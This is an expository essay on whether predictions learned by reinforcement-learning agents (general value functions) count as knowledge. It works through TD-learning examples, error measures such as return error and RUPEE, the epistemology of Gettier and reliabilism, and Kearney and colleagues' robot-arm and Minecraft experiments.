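# Alex Kearney and Patrick Pilarski on when a prediction counts as knowledge

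## How an agent learns predictions, and why they were proposed as knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, which are programs or robots that act, observe what follows, and learn from it. Some of its researchers, many of them at the University of Alberta, have proposed that everything an agent knows about its world can take the form of predictions of its future sensations. They call this proposal predictive knowledge. Alex Kearney, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues at Alberta asked what a prediction needs before it counts as knowledge. They answered that accuracy matters but is not enough, because an estimate can have a small error and still fail to anticipate anything. In their view, one also has to look at what the agent learned to make the prediction and whether the prediction helps it decide what to do.

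The criticism comes from inside the research programme. Kearney worked on it as a doctoral student in computing science. Pilarski, a professor of medicine who applies prediction learning to bionic limbs, had co-written the 2011 paper that gave these predictions their present form. Their series began with a four-page symposium paper, *Evaluating Predictive Knowledge* (2018), whose seven authors include Richard Sutton, the best-known advocate of the proposal. Kearney and Pilarski then brought in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019). Kearney, Anna Koop and Pilarski set out the experimental case at length in a 2020 preprint, *What's a good prediction?*, and published the finished article in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2022. Kearney's doctoral thesis, *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* (2023), includes the argument. Its preface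 credits Koop, with whom Kearney developed the central idea of these papers, although Koop's name is not on the 2019 one.

### General value functions

At each time step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ, which is a list of readings from its sensors, and takes an action aₜ. This repeats for as long as the agent runs. In predictive knowledge, the agent learns only from this stream of observations and actions, without a map or labels for what its camera sees.

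In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from now on, with near reward counting for more than distant reward. A general value function (GVF) extends this to any signal the agent can sense, such as a bump sensor or the angle of an elbow motor. Three things define a GVF. The cumulant, C, is the signal being predicted. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later values of the signal lose weight. The policy, π, is the behavior the prediction depends on, expressed as the probability of each action given what the agent observes.

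What the GVF estimates is the return, the discounted sum of the cumulant after time t:

Gₜ = Σₖ₌₀^∞ (∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ γₜ₊ⱼ) Cₜ₊ₖ₊₁

With a constant discount, this is Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ and so on. The general form multiplies the successive discounts together, which lets the sum stop early when some event occurs. Kearney and colleagues take the expectation of the sum because the same observation can lead to different futures. The target of a GVF is that average, but the agent sees only one actual sum at a time.

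To produce an estimate, the agent first turns the observation into a list of features, φ(o). One common method, tile coding, lays several offset grids over the range of the sensors. Each grid contributes a 1 for the tile that contains the current reading and a 0 for every other tile. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015), an earlier Alberta thesis, gives an example with two distance sensors and four grids of sixteen tiles, which makes 64 features, exactly four of which equal 1 at any moment. The agent keeps one weight for each feature, which it changes as it learns, and its estimate is the weighted sum v(o) = w·φ(o).

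### One update, with numbers

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave this example of modestly forward-looking knowledge: "If I keep moving, I will bump into something within a few seconds". Suppose a robot has to learn a version of this prediction, namely whether it will bump into something if it keeps walking.

The policy is to step forward every time. The cumulant is 1 on the step when the bump sensor fires and 0 otherwise. The discount is 0.9, dropping to 0 at the bump so that the sum ends there. The return is 1 if the bump comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes the step after that, and 0 if it never comes. The return therefore depends on both whether there will be a bump and how soon.

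Give the robot two features, "wall far" and "wall close", with current weights of 0.2 and 0.6. It sees a far wall, so its estimate is 0.2. It steps forward and feels nothing, so C = 0, but the wall now looks close and the estimate from here is 0.6. Discounted by one step, that is 0.54. Temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton published in 1988, treats this later figure as the better informed of the two and measures the gap:

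δ = C + γv(o′) − v(o) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34

The robot then moves the weights of whichever features were on by a fraction of that gap. The fraction is the step size, α. With α = 0.1:

w ← w + αδφ(o), so the "wall far" weight becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.234

On the next step the robot hits the wall, so C = 1 and the discount is 0. The error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which raises the "wall close" weight to 0.64. If every walk goes the same way, the weight for a far wall settles at 0.9 and the weight for a close wall at 1, which are the correct returns.

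The robot made the first of those two updates before it had touched anything. Learning this early is useful but risky, because a bad estimate at the second step would have spoiled the estimate at the first. An eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recently active features, lets later errors correct earlier predictions sooner. Each new error adjusts the weights of all these features in proportion to what remains of their traces. With a trace decay λ of 0.5, the error of 0.4 at the bump would also have raised the "wall far" weight by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.018, to 0.252.

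None of this takes much computing. Each update needs only two successive observations, after which the agent can discard the older one, and the arithmetic is the same however far ahead the prediction extends. The example assumes that the robot keeps walking. A robot that also does other things will follow that policy only occasionally. To learn from those fragments, it needs an off-policy method, which corrects for the difference between the policy the prediction is about and the robot's actual behaviour. Sutton and colleagues used such a method because they wanted their robot to learn about many policies at once, though it could follow only one at a time.

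### Questions, answers and return error

The cumulant, discount and policy are a GVF's question parameters, which determine what it predicts. The step size, trace decay and features are its answer parameters, called learning parameters in the 2022 article. Changing them leaves the question the same but can greatly affect how good the answer is. If the robot's only feature had come on whenever any wall was in view, the robot would have had to give the same answer at both distances, however much it walked. The comparisons at the centre of Kearney's argument are between two GVFs that share a question but differ in how they arrive at an answer.

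To say which answer is better, one needs a measure. Nobody can look up the expected return in the agent's stream, so researchers wait, record what the cumulant did over the following steps in a buffer of length b, and compute the return from the record:

G̃ₜ = Σₖ₌₀ᵇ (∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ γₜ₊ⱼ) Cₜ₊ₖ₊₁

The return error is G̃ₜ − v(oₜ). (In the 2019 paper, the formula for G̃ₜ already subtracts the estimate, so the error subtracts it twice; the later papers omit the extra term.) In the walk above, the cumulants after the first observation were 0 and then 1. The return was therefore 0.9, and the robot's first estimate of 0.2 had a return error of 0.7. This is about double the temporal-difference error for the same moment, and it could be computed only after the collision. If no event ends the sum, the buffer must be long enough for the discount to make the remaining terms negligible. With a constant discount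 of 0.9, a signal fifty steps later still has about half a per cent of its full weight.

Return error covers only the situations the agent recorded, which on a robot are a small fraction of the possible ones. It also suits only predictions about the policy the agent was following. For predictions about other policies, researchers use substitutes such as RUPEE, White's running measure of how close a GVF is to the best estimate its features allow.

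### Why call a prediction knowledge?

A control engineer could use these methods without thinking about knowledge. The argument for calling predictions knowledge began with a concern about maintenance. In a short note, Sutton (2001) reasoned that if designers do not want the burden of making sure that what their AI knows is correct, the AI will have to do this itself. It is easy to write down that there is a book on the table, but harder to spell out what would verify it, down to what one would see and feel when picking the book up.

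White suggests that much of common sense is already predictive. On this view, knowing that your keys are in the desk means predicting that you will see them if you open the drawer, and knowing about a chair means predicting what will happen if you try to sit on it. An agent can test such predictions by acting and observing the result, and can then correct itself. A database of facts depends instead on people or logical inference to keep it consistent, and as it grows, people make mistakes and the inference takes too much computation. Kearney adds that a system that learned about cats from labelled pictures cannot keep learning about them once the labels run out, whereas an agent that learns from its own stream of experience never runs out of data. She traces this outlook to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their understanding by experimenting with the world.

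Horde is an architecture that applies this idea with many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Each demon learns one GVF, and all of them learn in parallel from the same stream. One demon's prediction can also help define what another predicts. For example, one demon might learn "near an obstacle" as the chance of a high bump reading within a few seconds of random movement. Another could then predict whether following a wall to its end will leave the robot near an obstacle. The team ran Horde on the Critterbot, a custom-built robot with many sensors, including ones for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields. White later scaled the approach to 2,500 demons and some 300 policies. On a smaller robot, White also had a demon learn to predict front bumps. Its estimate rose as the robot drove at a wall and fell as the robot backed away, even when the driver stopped the approach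 before contact.

The 2011 paper also supplies the proposal's account of truth. A GVF is accurate, on this account, to the extent that its numbers match the value function it approximates, meaning the true expected return. The paper acknowledges that this can rarely be measured exactly. White gives a more practical standard, under which a prediction is correct insofar as it matches what actually occurs when the agent takes the course of action in question. Return error fits White's standard because it compares a prediction with what did happen, rather than with an ideal average over everything that could happen. Kearney and Pilarski accept agreement with observation as a test of truth, but deny that it shows a prediction to be justified.

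Ring (2021) gives the boldest version of the proposal in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, an essay that had existed since about 2013. Ring's predictive knowledge hypothesis holds that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensorimotor stream, the running record of sensations and movements. On Ring's view, "my keys are in my pocket" is the same as the prediction, held with high probability, that I would feel the keys if I put my hand in my pocket, whether or not I ever do. Ring contrasts this with CYC, a very large hand-built database of facts, which once relied on visitors to its website to say whether most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. Ring thinks CYC lacked experience of lifting things.

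Ring supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which an agent with pixels, touch and a few actions builds twelve layers of predictions, ending with something like walls, rooms and floor plans. Ring designed these layers rather than having an agent discover them. Similarly, Kearney and Pilarski observe that engineers chose by hand what to predict and how to use it in the bionic limbs and laser welders where GVFs have proved useful. Ring also lists usefulness to the agent among the marks of good knowledge and calls it perhaps the most critical one, which is relevant to Kearney's conclusion. Ring says an inaccurate and very incomplete picture of the world can still serve us well.

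### Sutton's position in 2025 and 2026

Sutton's claim is a little narrower than Ring's. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, lecture slides from the early 2020s, he says that "to know is to predict experience", but he excludes mathematics because it is true in any world and so is not about this one. He also concedes "quite a gap" between predictions of sensation and facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. He replies to doubters that an agent learns about the world only through its sensors, so any fact it has about the world must ultimately be a fact about its experience. That step is open to challenge, because even if all evidence arrives through the senses, the claims it supports may be about something other than experience.

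He has since applied the argument of the 2001 note to large language models. In September 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that their framework contains no definition of "actual knowledge", and that a system which keeps learning must have some way to tell what is right during its normal interaction with the world. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that language models lack goals and struggle to check facts for themselves, according to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a Chinese press report. He argued that agents that learn from experience can keep correcting what they know, and cited AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, as evidence that this approach works.

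Sutton has meanwhile shifted his emphasis from single GVFs towards models that an agent can plan with. Two days later in Shanghai, he presented an architecture named OaK, for Options and Knowledge, where an option is a policy together with a condition for stopping. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton criticized the industry for building world models as low-level physics simulators, when they should be used to answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" In OaK, the agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for each, so engineers would no longer choose what it learns. Sutton admitted that OaK cannot be built yet.

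That same month he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab, a laboratory for AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His co-founder is his former student Khurram Javed. The two defend what they call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must continually update its approximations. So far this is a plan, and its central assumption is that an agent can work its way up from predictions about its sensors to questions like the one about the job. The predictions made by Horde and White's robots were much closer to the sensors than such questions are.

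## Whether an accurate prediction is a justified one

A robot whose estimates stay close to the return has correctly predicted something about its future sensations. In 2019 Kearney and Pilarski asked whether this is enough for knowledge. They turned to epistemology because it distinguishes a system that knows something from one that merely responds reliably to stimuli.

Kearney and Pilarski accept that accuracy has some bearing on justification, but they give two arguments that it cannot establish justification alone. One is about which situations a prediction should be tested in, and the other is about predictions that are accurate for a poor reason. Kearney and Pilarski move from one to the other without a break, but the two arguments require different evidence and are open to different objections.

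### Belief, truth and justification

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and the belief is justified. Kearney and Pilarski illustrate each condition with a case where it fails. People with blindsight can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and they do better than chance at certain visual tasks. But they do not believe their answers are accurate, so they do not claim to know. Someone who sincerely believes the moon is made of cheese does not know what it is made of, because the belief is false. And if a passer-by's directions to the nearest café happen to be correct, we would say the passer-by was lucky. Justification is supposed to separate such luck from being right for good reasons.

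Kearney and Pilarski leave belief aside and look for the other two conditions of knowledge, truth and justification, in GVFs. They say that an agent making a prediction is asserting something about the world as it appears in the agent's data stream. They count the assertion as more true when the prediction's return error is lower.

This kind of truth comes in degrees, unlike the truth about the moon, and it depends on how things happened to turn out. Suppose a robot predicts the toss of a fair coin, with a cumulant of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a discount of 0. The best possible estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every toss. A robot that guesses 1 has no error when the coin lands heads. A single observed return is therefore a poor test even of truth, and the test needs some kind of averaging from the start.

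Leaving belief aside also creates a problem. A GVF's estimate is a number produced by a learning rule, and a robot could compute thousands of these estimates without relying on any. Kearney and Pilarski assume something close to belief when they describe every prediction as an assertion. A critic could say that a GVF is more like the person with blindsight, who responds accurately without holding a view. On that view, a prediction that passed Kearney and Pilarski's tests would meet only two of the three traditional conditions for knowledge.

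### From Gettier to the barn facades

It is unclear what could serve as justification for a GVF. Philosophers disagree about what justification is even for people, and about whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge. Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that it is not. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is not knowledge.

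Kearney and Pilarski adapt a case from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they pass, and he identifies one building as a barn. He has excellent eyesight and enough time to look, and the barn is in full view. Most of us would say he knows that it is a barn. Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not met one yet, and the building in front of him is a real barn. But he would have taken a facade for a barn too, so we are inclined to say that he does not know it is a barn after all.

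In both versions, Henry has the same evidence, his belief is true, and the real barn causes it, so Goldman's earlier causal theory could not explain the difference. He then proposed that to know something by perception, a person must be able to tell the actual situation apart from relevant situations in which the belief would be false. Henry cannot tell a barn from a facade, and the facades nearby make that alternative relevant. Goldman left open exactly which alternatives are relevant, asking, for instance, whether it would matter if the only facades were in Sweden.

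Goldman therefore used the barn example to argue that knowledge depends on reliability, as long as reliability includes what would have happened as well as what did. In 1979 he extended the idea from knowledge to justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), his central proposal was that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the share of beliefs produced by that process that are true. This view is called reliabilism.

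Robert Brandom used the same barn example against reliabilism in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). *Inferentialism and knowledge* (Zalabardo, 2017) sets out his argument and tries to answer it. Brandom imagines a county with one real barn and 999 facades. Within the county, someone who identifies barns by looking at them is very unreliable. But the county is one of a hundred in its state, and the others have only real barns, so within the state the same person is reliable. If facades predominate in the rest of the country, the person is unreliable within the country, and if real barns predominate in the world, the person is reliable within the world. Each area gives a definite answer, but Brandom argues that nothing in the world makes one of them the correct one to use, so the facts about barns do not settle whether the person is reliable.

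Brandom still allows that people can know things about barns. On his account, to call someone's belief knowledge is partly to treat the person as entitled to the belief and to endorse it oneself. Reliability can be a ground for the entitlement, but somebody has to make the assessment. This is awkward for predictive knowledge, which was attractive because an agent could check what it knows without anyone's help.

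### Which states should count?

Kearney and Pilarski replace the barns with states, the situations in which an agent might make a prediction. They begin with a GVF that outputs random values. On some time step it will match the return exactly, but that match is no evidence that it is accurate in general. To judge its accuracy, we have to choose a period or a collection of states over which to measure its error. They see a practical difficulty in this choice, because a robot can record only so much, and a conceptual one, because nothing in the world makes one set of states the right choice. Kearney and colleagues restate the point in 2022 without the epistemology, saying that return error "is not objective" and implicitly weights errors in some states more heavily than errors in others.

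Suppose a robot spends 95 per cent of its time in corridors and 5 per cent in doorways. Estimate A has an average error of 0.05 in corridors and 0.7 in doorways. Estimate B has an error of 0.2 in both. If corridors and doorways count equally, A's error is 0.375 and B is better. If each is weighted by the time the robot spends there, A's error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 0.08, and A is better. The ranking of the same two estimates therefore depends on the weighting.

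Zalabardo's answer to Brandom suggests a way to choose. What matters about the facades, he argues, is the risk that Henry will be wrong, and this depends on how likely he is to find himself in front of one. When there is no barn in front of him, the probability that he believes there is one is

P(believes | no barn) = P(believes | facade) × P(facade | no barn) + P(believes | neither) × P(neither | no barn)

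where "neither" means a place with no barn and no facade. The facades are convincing, so P(believes | facade) is close to 1, and hardly anyone sees a barn in an empty field, so P(believes | neither) is close to 0. The risk is therefore roughly the chance that, when Henry is not facing a barn, he is facing a facade. Every facade in the world counts towards this, but nearby ones count for much more because he is more likely to come across them. It is no longer necessary to draw a border around the county or the state.

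Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity. Researchers often define the error of a value function as an average over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. In the example above, this measure would favor A. The agent's behavior and its surroundings determine the weighting, so it is not arbitrary.

Weighting states by how often the robot visits them still leaves some choices open. A robot that learns to do something new will visit different states, so a prediction can become better or worse justified without itself changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty for people, which it calls the temporality problem. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to decide which years count when judging a belief based on one. Weighting by visits also gives little weight to rare states, even those where a mistake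 would break the robot.

The choice-of-states argument shows that return error means little until someone specifies which states it covers, but not that justification needs something besides reliability. Another measure of a prediction's quality, computed from the same experience, would also depend on which states the agent had been in. Kearney and Pilarski suggest that internal signals about learning might help justify a prediction, but those signals also come from a limited stretch of experience.

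### Lower error for a poor reason

The other argument rests on a demonstration with a robot arm. Kearney and Pilarski trained two GVFs on data recorded while a person controlled the arm during a manipulation task. Both used the angle of the elbow motor in radians as the cumulant and a discount of 0.99, which they say corresponds to about 2.5 seconds of operation. With that discount, the weights on future readings add up to 100, so the prediction extends roughly a hundred time steps ahead. Both GVFs learned by temporal-difference learning with a step size of 0.033 and a trace decay of 0.999, high enough that an error at one moment still corrects estimates from two seconds earlier. They differed only in the features they used to make their estimates.

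One of them learned a tracking estimate, which repeats the signal's latest value and so changes only after the signal does. The other learned an anticipatory estimate, which rose or fell before the elbow angle did. But the tracking estimate had the lower return error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial, so someone who judged the two by reliability alone would have to call it better justified. Kearney and Pilarski reject this conclusion because they think the tracking estimate "isn't a prediction at all". They say engineers need to be able to recognize predictions that have low error for poor reasons, especially if machines are to choose what they learn.

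This supports only the poor-reason argument. The choice-of-states argument would need a case in which the ranking of two predictions depends on which states are considered, as it does for A and B. Here the tracking estimate is more accurate over the entire trial. If its error was lower at every moment, as Kearney and Pilarski describe, its average error would be lower under any weighting of those moments, including Zalabardo's. His reply to Brandom may therefore defend reliability in the barn case, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the elbow case.

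The evidence is also limited. Kearney and Pilarski plot the errors for a single trial and give no average. They do not identify the two sets of features, so a reader cannot tell why one estimate followed the signal and the other anticipated it. Still, one clear example is enough to refute the claim that the estimate with lower error always anticipates the signal better.

It is less certain that the example also refutes reliabilism. A reliabilist can reply that return error measures the wrong kind of reliability. Goldman's test is whether a person could tell the actual situation from a relevant alternative. When an arm's elbow will stay where it is, the relevant alternative would be that the elbow is about to move. A tracking estimate does not distinguish the two situations, because it gives the same output in both until the movement starts. The case resembles that of Henry in the county of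 facades, who is right about the barn in front of him but would have said the same of a fake.

Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, makes this reply more exact. He argues that "reliable" covers several measures, which statisticians already distinguish, and that the right one depends on what a person is trying to know. One is precision, the share of positive reports that are correct. Another is recall, the share of actual positives that a process detects. An art collector who wants to be sure that a painting is a Picasso before buying it needs high precision. The collector would also need high recall to find every Picasso on the market.

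Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments and the elbow is about to start moving at ten of them. An estimate that only follows the signal never predicts a movement. It is right at the other 990 moments, or 99 per cent, but its recall for coming movements is zero. Suppose an anticipatory estimate predicts eight of the ten movements and also gives 30 false alarms. It is right at 968 moments, or 96.8 per cent, and its recall is 80 per cent. It is less accurate, but anyone who needs warning of a movement would choose it. However, its precision is only 21 per cent, so a controller that acted on every warning would usually act when no movement was coming.

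Zalabardo's own measure of knowledge is also a measure of reliability, and it gives the same ranking. He asks how much more likely a person is to believe something if it is true than if it is false. In the example, the tracking estimate always indicates "no movement coming", whether or not that is true, so its ratio is 1. The anticipatory estimate indicates it 97 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, a ratio of nearly 5.

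If this reply works, the demonstration shows that return error is a poor measure of reliability when the agent needs advance warning, not that an estimate can be reliable without being justified. But the reply depends on what the agent needs, and the cumulant, discount and policy were supposed to specify exactly what a GVF is about. They specify a discounted sum of angles and give no special weight to when the elbow starts to move. By that standard, the tracking estimate was better. Kearney and Pilarski object that being accurate does not make a prediction useful, which is true, but usefulness is different from justification. An agent can be well justified in a belief that doesn't help it, such as that its elbow will probably stay about where it is.

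A stronger case against reliabilism would involve a prediction that reliably gave warning of changes and still seemed unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Laurence BonJour with a human case of this kind. Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and one day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, however reliable its source. Reliabilists have several answers, including that Norman's power resembles others we have learned to distrust. The corresponding question for a GVF is whether an agent needs some grasp of why its prediction works for the prediction to be justified, or whether it only needs the prediction to work. Kearney and Pilarski's example does not test this, because their tracking estimate gives no warning of changes.

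Nobody in philosophy or reinforcement learning appears to have published a reply to their paper. Papers that discuss it have tended to accept it. For example, *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites it for the claim that a prediction must be justified and true to count as knowledge, but doesn't examine the arguments. It adds that the explanatory value of GVFs is still undetermined. Kearney continued to look for justification inside the learner. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) describes how an agent might monitor its own learning to explain its estimates to itself.

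### Does a single prediction mean anything?

Kearney also wrote a companion paper, *Making Meaning* (2019), for the same conference with Oliver Oxton, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo. An agent must be able to represent a wall before it can know, or be justified in believing, that there is one ahead, and Kearney and Oxton argue that a GVF alone does not provide that ability.

Kearney and Oxton use the theory of signs of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which meaning involves an object, a sign of it and an interpretation. If a bonfire is the object and its smoke is the sign, the interpretation might be that there are people in the forest. The theory rests on three categories, which Kearney and Oxton rename Sensation, Perception and Generality. Sensation is the smoke as the senses receive it, before any comparison or analysis. Perception connects one sensation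 with another, as when smoke brings fire to mind. Generality applies a general idea to the particular case. The same smoke could come from a campfire or from lightning, and deciding which gives the smoke its meaning.

A GVF has the first two. The raw observation is Sensation, and the estimate is Perception because it relates what the agent senses and does to the signal it is predicting. According to Kearney and Oxton, a GVF lacks Generality, since learning blends all the agent's experiences of a situation into one expectation. In the walking example from the previous section, hitting the wall raised the weight for "wall close" from 0.6 to 0.64. The new weight doesn't record which wall it was, so the robot cannot use it to work out that the wall it has just hit is the one it hit ten or a hundred steps ago. It can only tell how far this experience differed from what it expects in such situations.

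They conclude that predictions have no meaning independent of any other process. This conclusion depends on accepting Peirce's account of signs, and they acknowledge that some other theories do not require Generality. They argue that choosing a more lenient theory would not help anyone build a better agent. Researchers have found it very hard to get from predictions about sensations to the idea of an object, a difficulty known as the abstraction gap. Calling the predictions meaningful would not close that gap.

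The argument does not refute Ring's hypothesis that knowledge reduces to sets of predictions, because Kearney and Oxton's conclusion is about individual GVFs. They think the answer may lie in connecting predictions, and they suggest a model that covers every action the agent could take in a state and what would follow from each, so that the agent can compare situations. They did not build such a model, and it is not obvious that it would recognize a particular wall. If two walls look the same and respond to every action in the same way, the model will treat them as one unless the agent also keeps track of where it is.

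## How error measures can prefer a useless prediction

The robot-arm recording showed that a tracking estimate can have lower return error than an anticipatory one, but not why. *What's a good prediction?*, the 2022 article by Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, begins with a simpler case. The cumulant is a square pulse, which jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0. The discount is 0.3, so the return depends almost entirely on the next two or three steps. A perfect prediction would rise just before the pulse begins and fall just before it ends.

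Kearney and colleagues draw two imperfect estimates of this return. One tracks the pulse by repeating the last value the agent observed. The other rises and falls ahead of the pulse but does not quite match the return. Over the period they show, the tracking estimate has the lower total error. But they point out that it would not help an agent avoid a collision, because it would change only after the collision.

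### How a late estimate can win

The article gives no totals for the two curves, so the following numbers are an added illustration. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ, or 0.7, makes it level off at 1 during a long pulse, as the signal does. In this example, the pulse lasts ten steps. The tracking estimate equals the current signal, while the anticipatory estimate has perfect timing but is always 30 per cent too low.

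| Moment | Scaled return | Tracking estimate | Its error | Anticipatory estimate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the pulse | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One step before the pulse | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Middle of the pulse | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Next-to-last step of the pulse | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Last step of the pulse | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

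The tracking estimate is wrong only around the two edges of the pulse. Its errors at each edge are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, so its total absolute error is

2 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …) = 2/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.86

A longer pulse adds almost nothing to this total, but the anticipatory estimate is wrong by 30 per cent of the return at every step. The scaled return adds up to the length of the pulse, so the anticipatory estimate's total error for a ten-step pulse is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. This is slightly higher than the other total, and the gap grows as the pulse gets longer. For a nine-step pulse, the anticipatory estimate would have had the lower total, at 2.7.

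Squared error reverses the result for the ten-step pulse, because it makes a few errors of 1 count much more than many errors of 0.3. The totals are about 2.20 for the tracking estimate and 0.84 for the anticipatory one. Even under squared error, the tracking estimate would have the lower total if the pulse lasted 26 steps or more. The ranking would also change if errors near the edges counted more than the others. In this respect the pulse differs from the robot arm, where the tracking estimate had the lower error from moment to moment.

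Small changes to the set-up also affect which estimate has the lower error. In the 2020 preprint, Kearney and colleagues describe the tracking estimate as the cumulant's value at the previous time step. If that means one more step of delay, its total absolute error rises to 4.86, and it has a lower error than the anticipatory estimate only for pulses of 17 steps or more. Scaling the return also helps the tracking estimate. The unscaled return reaches 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43, so an estimate that repeated the signal would be too low as well as late, and would have the higher error at any pulse length. A GVF that learned to track could avoid being too low, because its weights can settle at the scale of the return.

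Neither estimate is the best possible, since one with the right timing and height would have no error under either measure. An agent that could keep reducing its error would therefore eventually have to anticipate the pulse. But error can mislead the agent when it has to choose between flawed estimates. This will happen often, either because the agent is still learning or because its features cannot represent the return.

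### Predicting touch in Minecraft

To see what happens when an agent builds on a tracking estimate, Kearney and colleagues adapted Ring's thought experiment about learning the layout of a room from touch. They placed an agent in a pen in the video game Minecraft. The pen was 30 by 30 and two blocks high, and each wall had a base of a different colour and a silver column in the middle. At every step the agent received a signal for whether it was touching something and an image of 320 by 480 pixels, of which it used a random sample of 100 pixels.

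The agent learned three predictions. "Touch" predicted whether the agent would feel a surface if it reached out. "Touch-left" and "touch-right" predicted whether the touch prediction would become active if the agent turned left or right. Both used the touch estimate as their cumulant, the signal to be predicted, so any fault in it would affect what the agent learned about the walls beside it.

Kearney and colleagues trained two versions of this network for 250,000 steps, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The touch prediction used tile-coded features in one version and only a constant input of 1 in the other. A GVF with a constant input has a single weight, so at any given moment its estimate is the same whatever the agent sees, and it changes only when learning changes the weight. Suppose the weight is 0.1, the discount is 0 and the step size is 0.5. If the agent reaches out and feels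 a wall, the error is 0.9 and the weight rises to 0.55. When it reaches out and feels nothing, the weight falls again.

The result is a tracking estimate, which adds little to what the agent already knows from its touch sensor. Kearney and colleagues wanted the prediction to express whether the agent could touch a wall, so that the agent wouldn't have to try touching one to find out. They chose the constant input because it clearly could not do this.

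### What RUPEE measures

These predictions are off-policy, so Kearney and colleagues replaced return error with RUPEE, the measure White designed for such cases. It uses the temporal-difference error δ, the eligibility trace e, the features φ and an extra set of weights ĥ. At each step, the agent makes these updates:

ĥ ← ĥ + αₕ(δe − (ĥ·φ)φ)

τ ← (1 − β₀)τ + β₀, then β ← β₀/τ

d ← (1 − β)d + βδe

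RUPEE = √|ĥ·d|

Here d is a moving average of δe, and β₀ sets how quickly old values fade from it. τ starts at 0 and makes d behave like an ordinary average while there are few samples. (The 2022 article says that a higher β gives a longer average, but in this formula it gives a shorter one.) The weights ĥ, with their own step size αₕ, learn to predict the GVF's errors from its features. RUPEE is high when the features predict the errors, because the GVF could still use them to improve, and close to zero when they don't, however large the errors are.

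A constant input can therefore score well. Suppose a wall is within reach on 10 per cent of steps, the agent always reaches out, and the discount and trace decay are 0. The best constant estimate is 0.1. It is too low by 0.9 when the wall is within reach and too high by 0.1 otherwise, and these errors average to zero across all steps. The input is the same in both situations, so RUPEE is zero even though the average absolute error is 0.18.

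A second GVF has two features, "wall near" and "wall far", and has so far learned estimates of 0.8 and 0. Its average absolute error is only 0.02. But its average error is still 0.2 when a wall is near, and because it has a feature for that case, the relevant entry of ĥ is 0.2. The matching entry of d is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so RUPEE is √(0.2 × 0.02), or about 0.063. The constant estimate has a better RUPEE, zero, even though its average absolute error is nine times as large. More training would bring the second GVF's RUPEE down to zero, but that would only tie with the constant estimate.

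White had already warned that the error RUPEE estimates can be zero when predictions are inaccurate. RUPEE worked well as a measure of learning progress on the Critterbot, where he compared it with prediction error for 245 predictions using the same features. The two measures followed similar curves over nearly three hours of learning, and both jumped when he reversed the sign of every weight halfway through. This result doesn't carry over to comparing predictions that use different features, because each then has a different best estimate.

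White also used a measure that gives a constant estimate a poor score. It divides the mean squared error by the variance of the returns, so an estimate fixed at the average return scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0. To compute it, the robot had to stop learning periodically and follow one of the policies for 50 steps. These tests took about half of a 6.7-hour run, and RUPEE was meant to avoid spending time this way.

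### False walls

In Minecraft, the touch prediction with the constant input accumulated RUPEE more slowly than the tile-coded one throughout the experiment, so anyone choosing between them by RUPEE would have kept the constant input. Kearney and colleagues then averaged each prediction's estimates over 150 occasions, five from each trial, when the agent walked up to a wall and turned left. The tile-coded estimate rose as the agent approached the wall and fell as it turned away. The constant-input estimate rose only after the agent had touched the wall.

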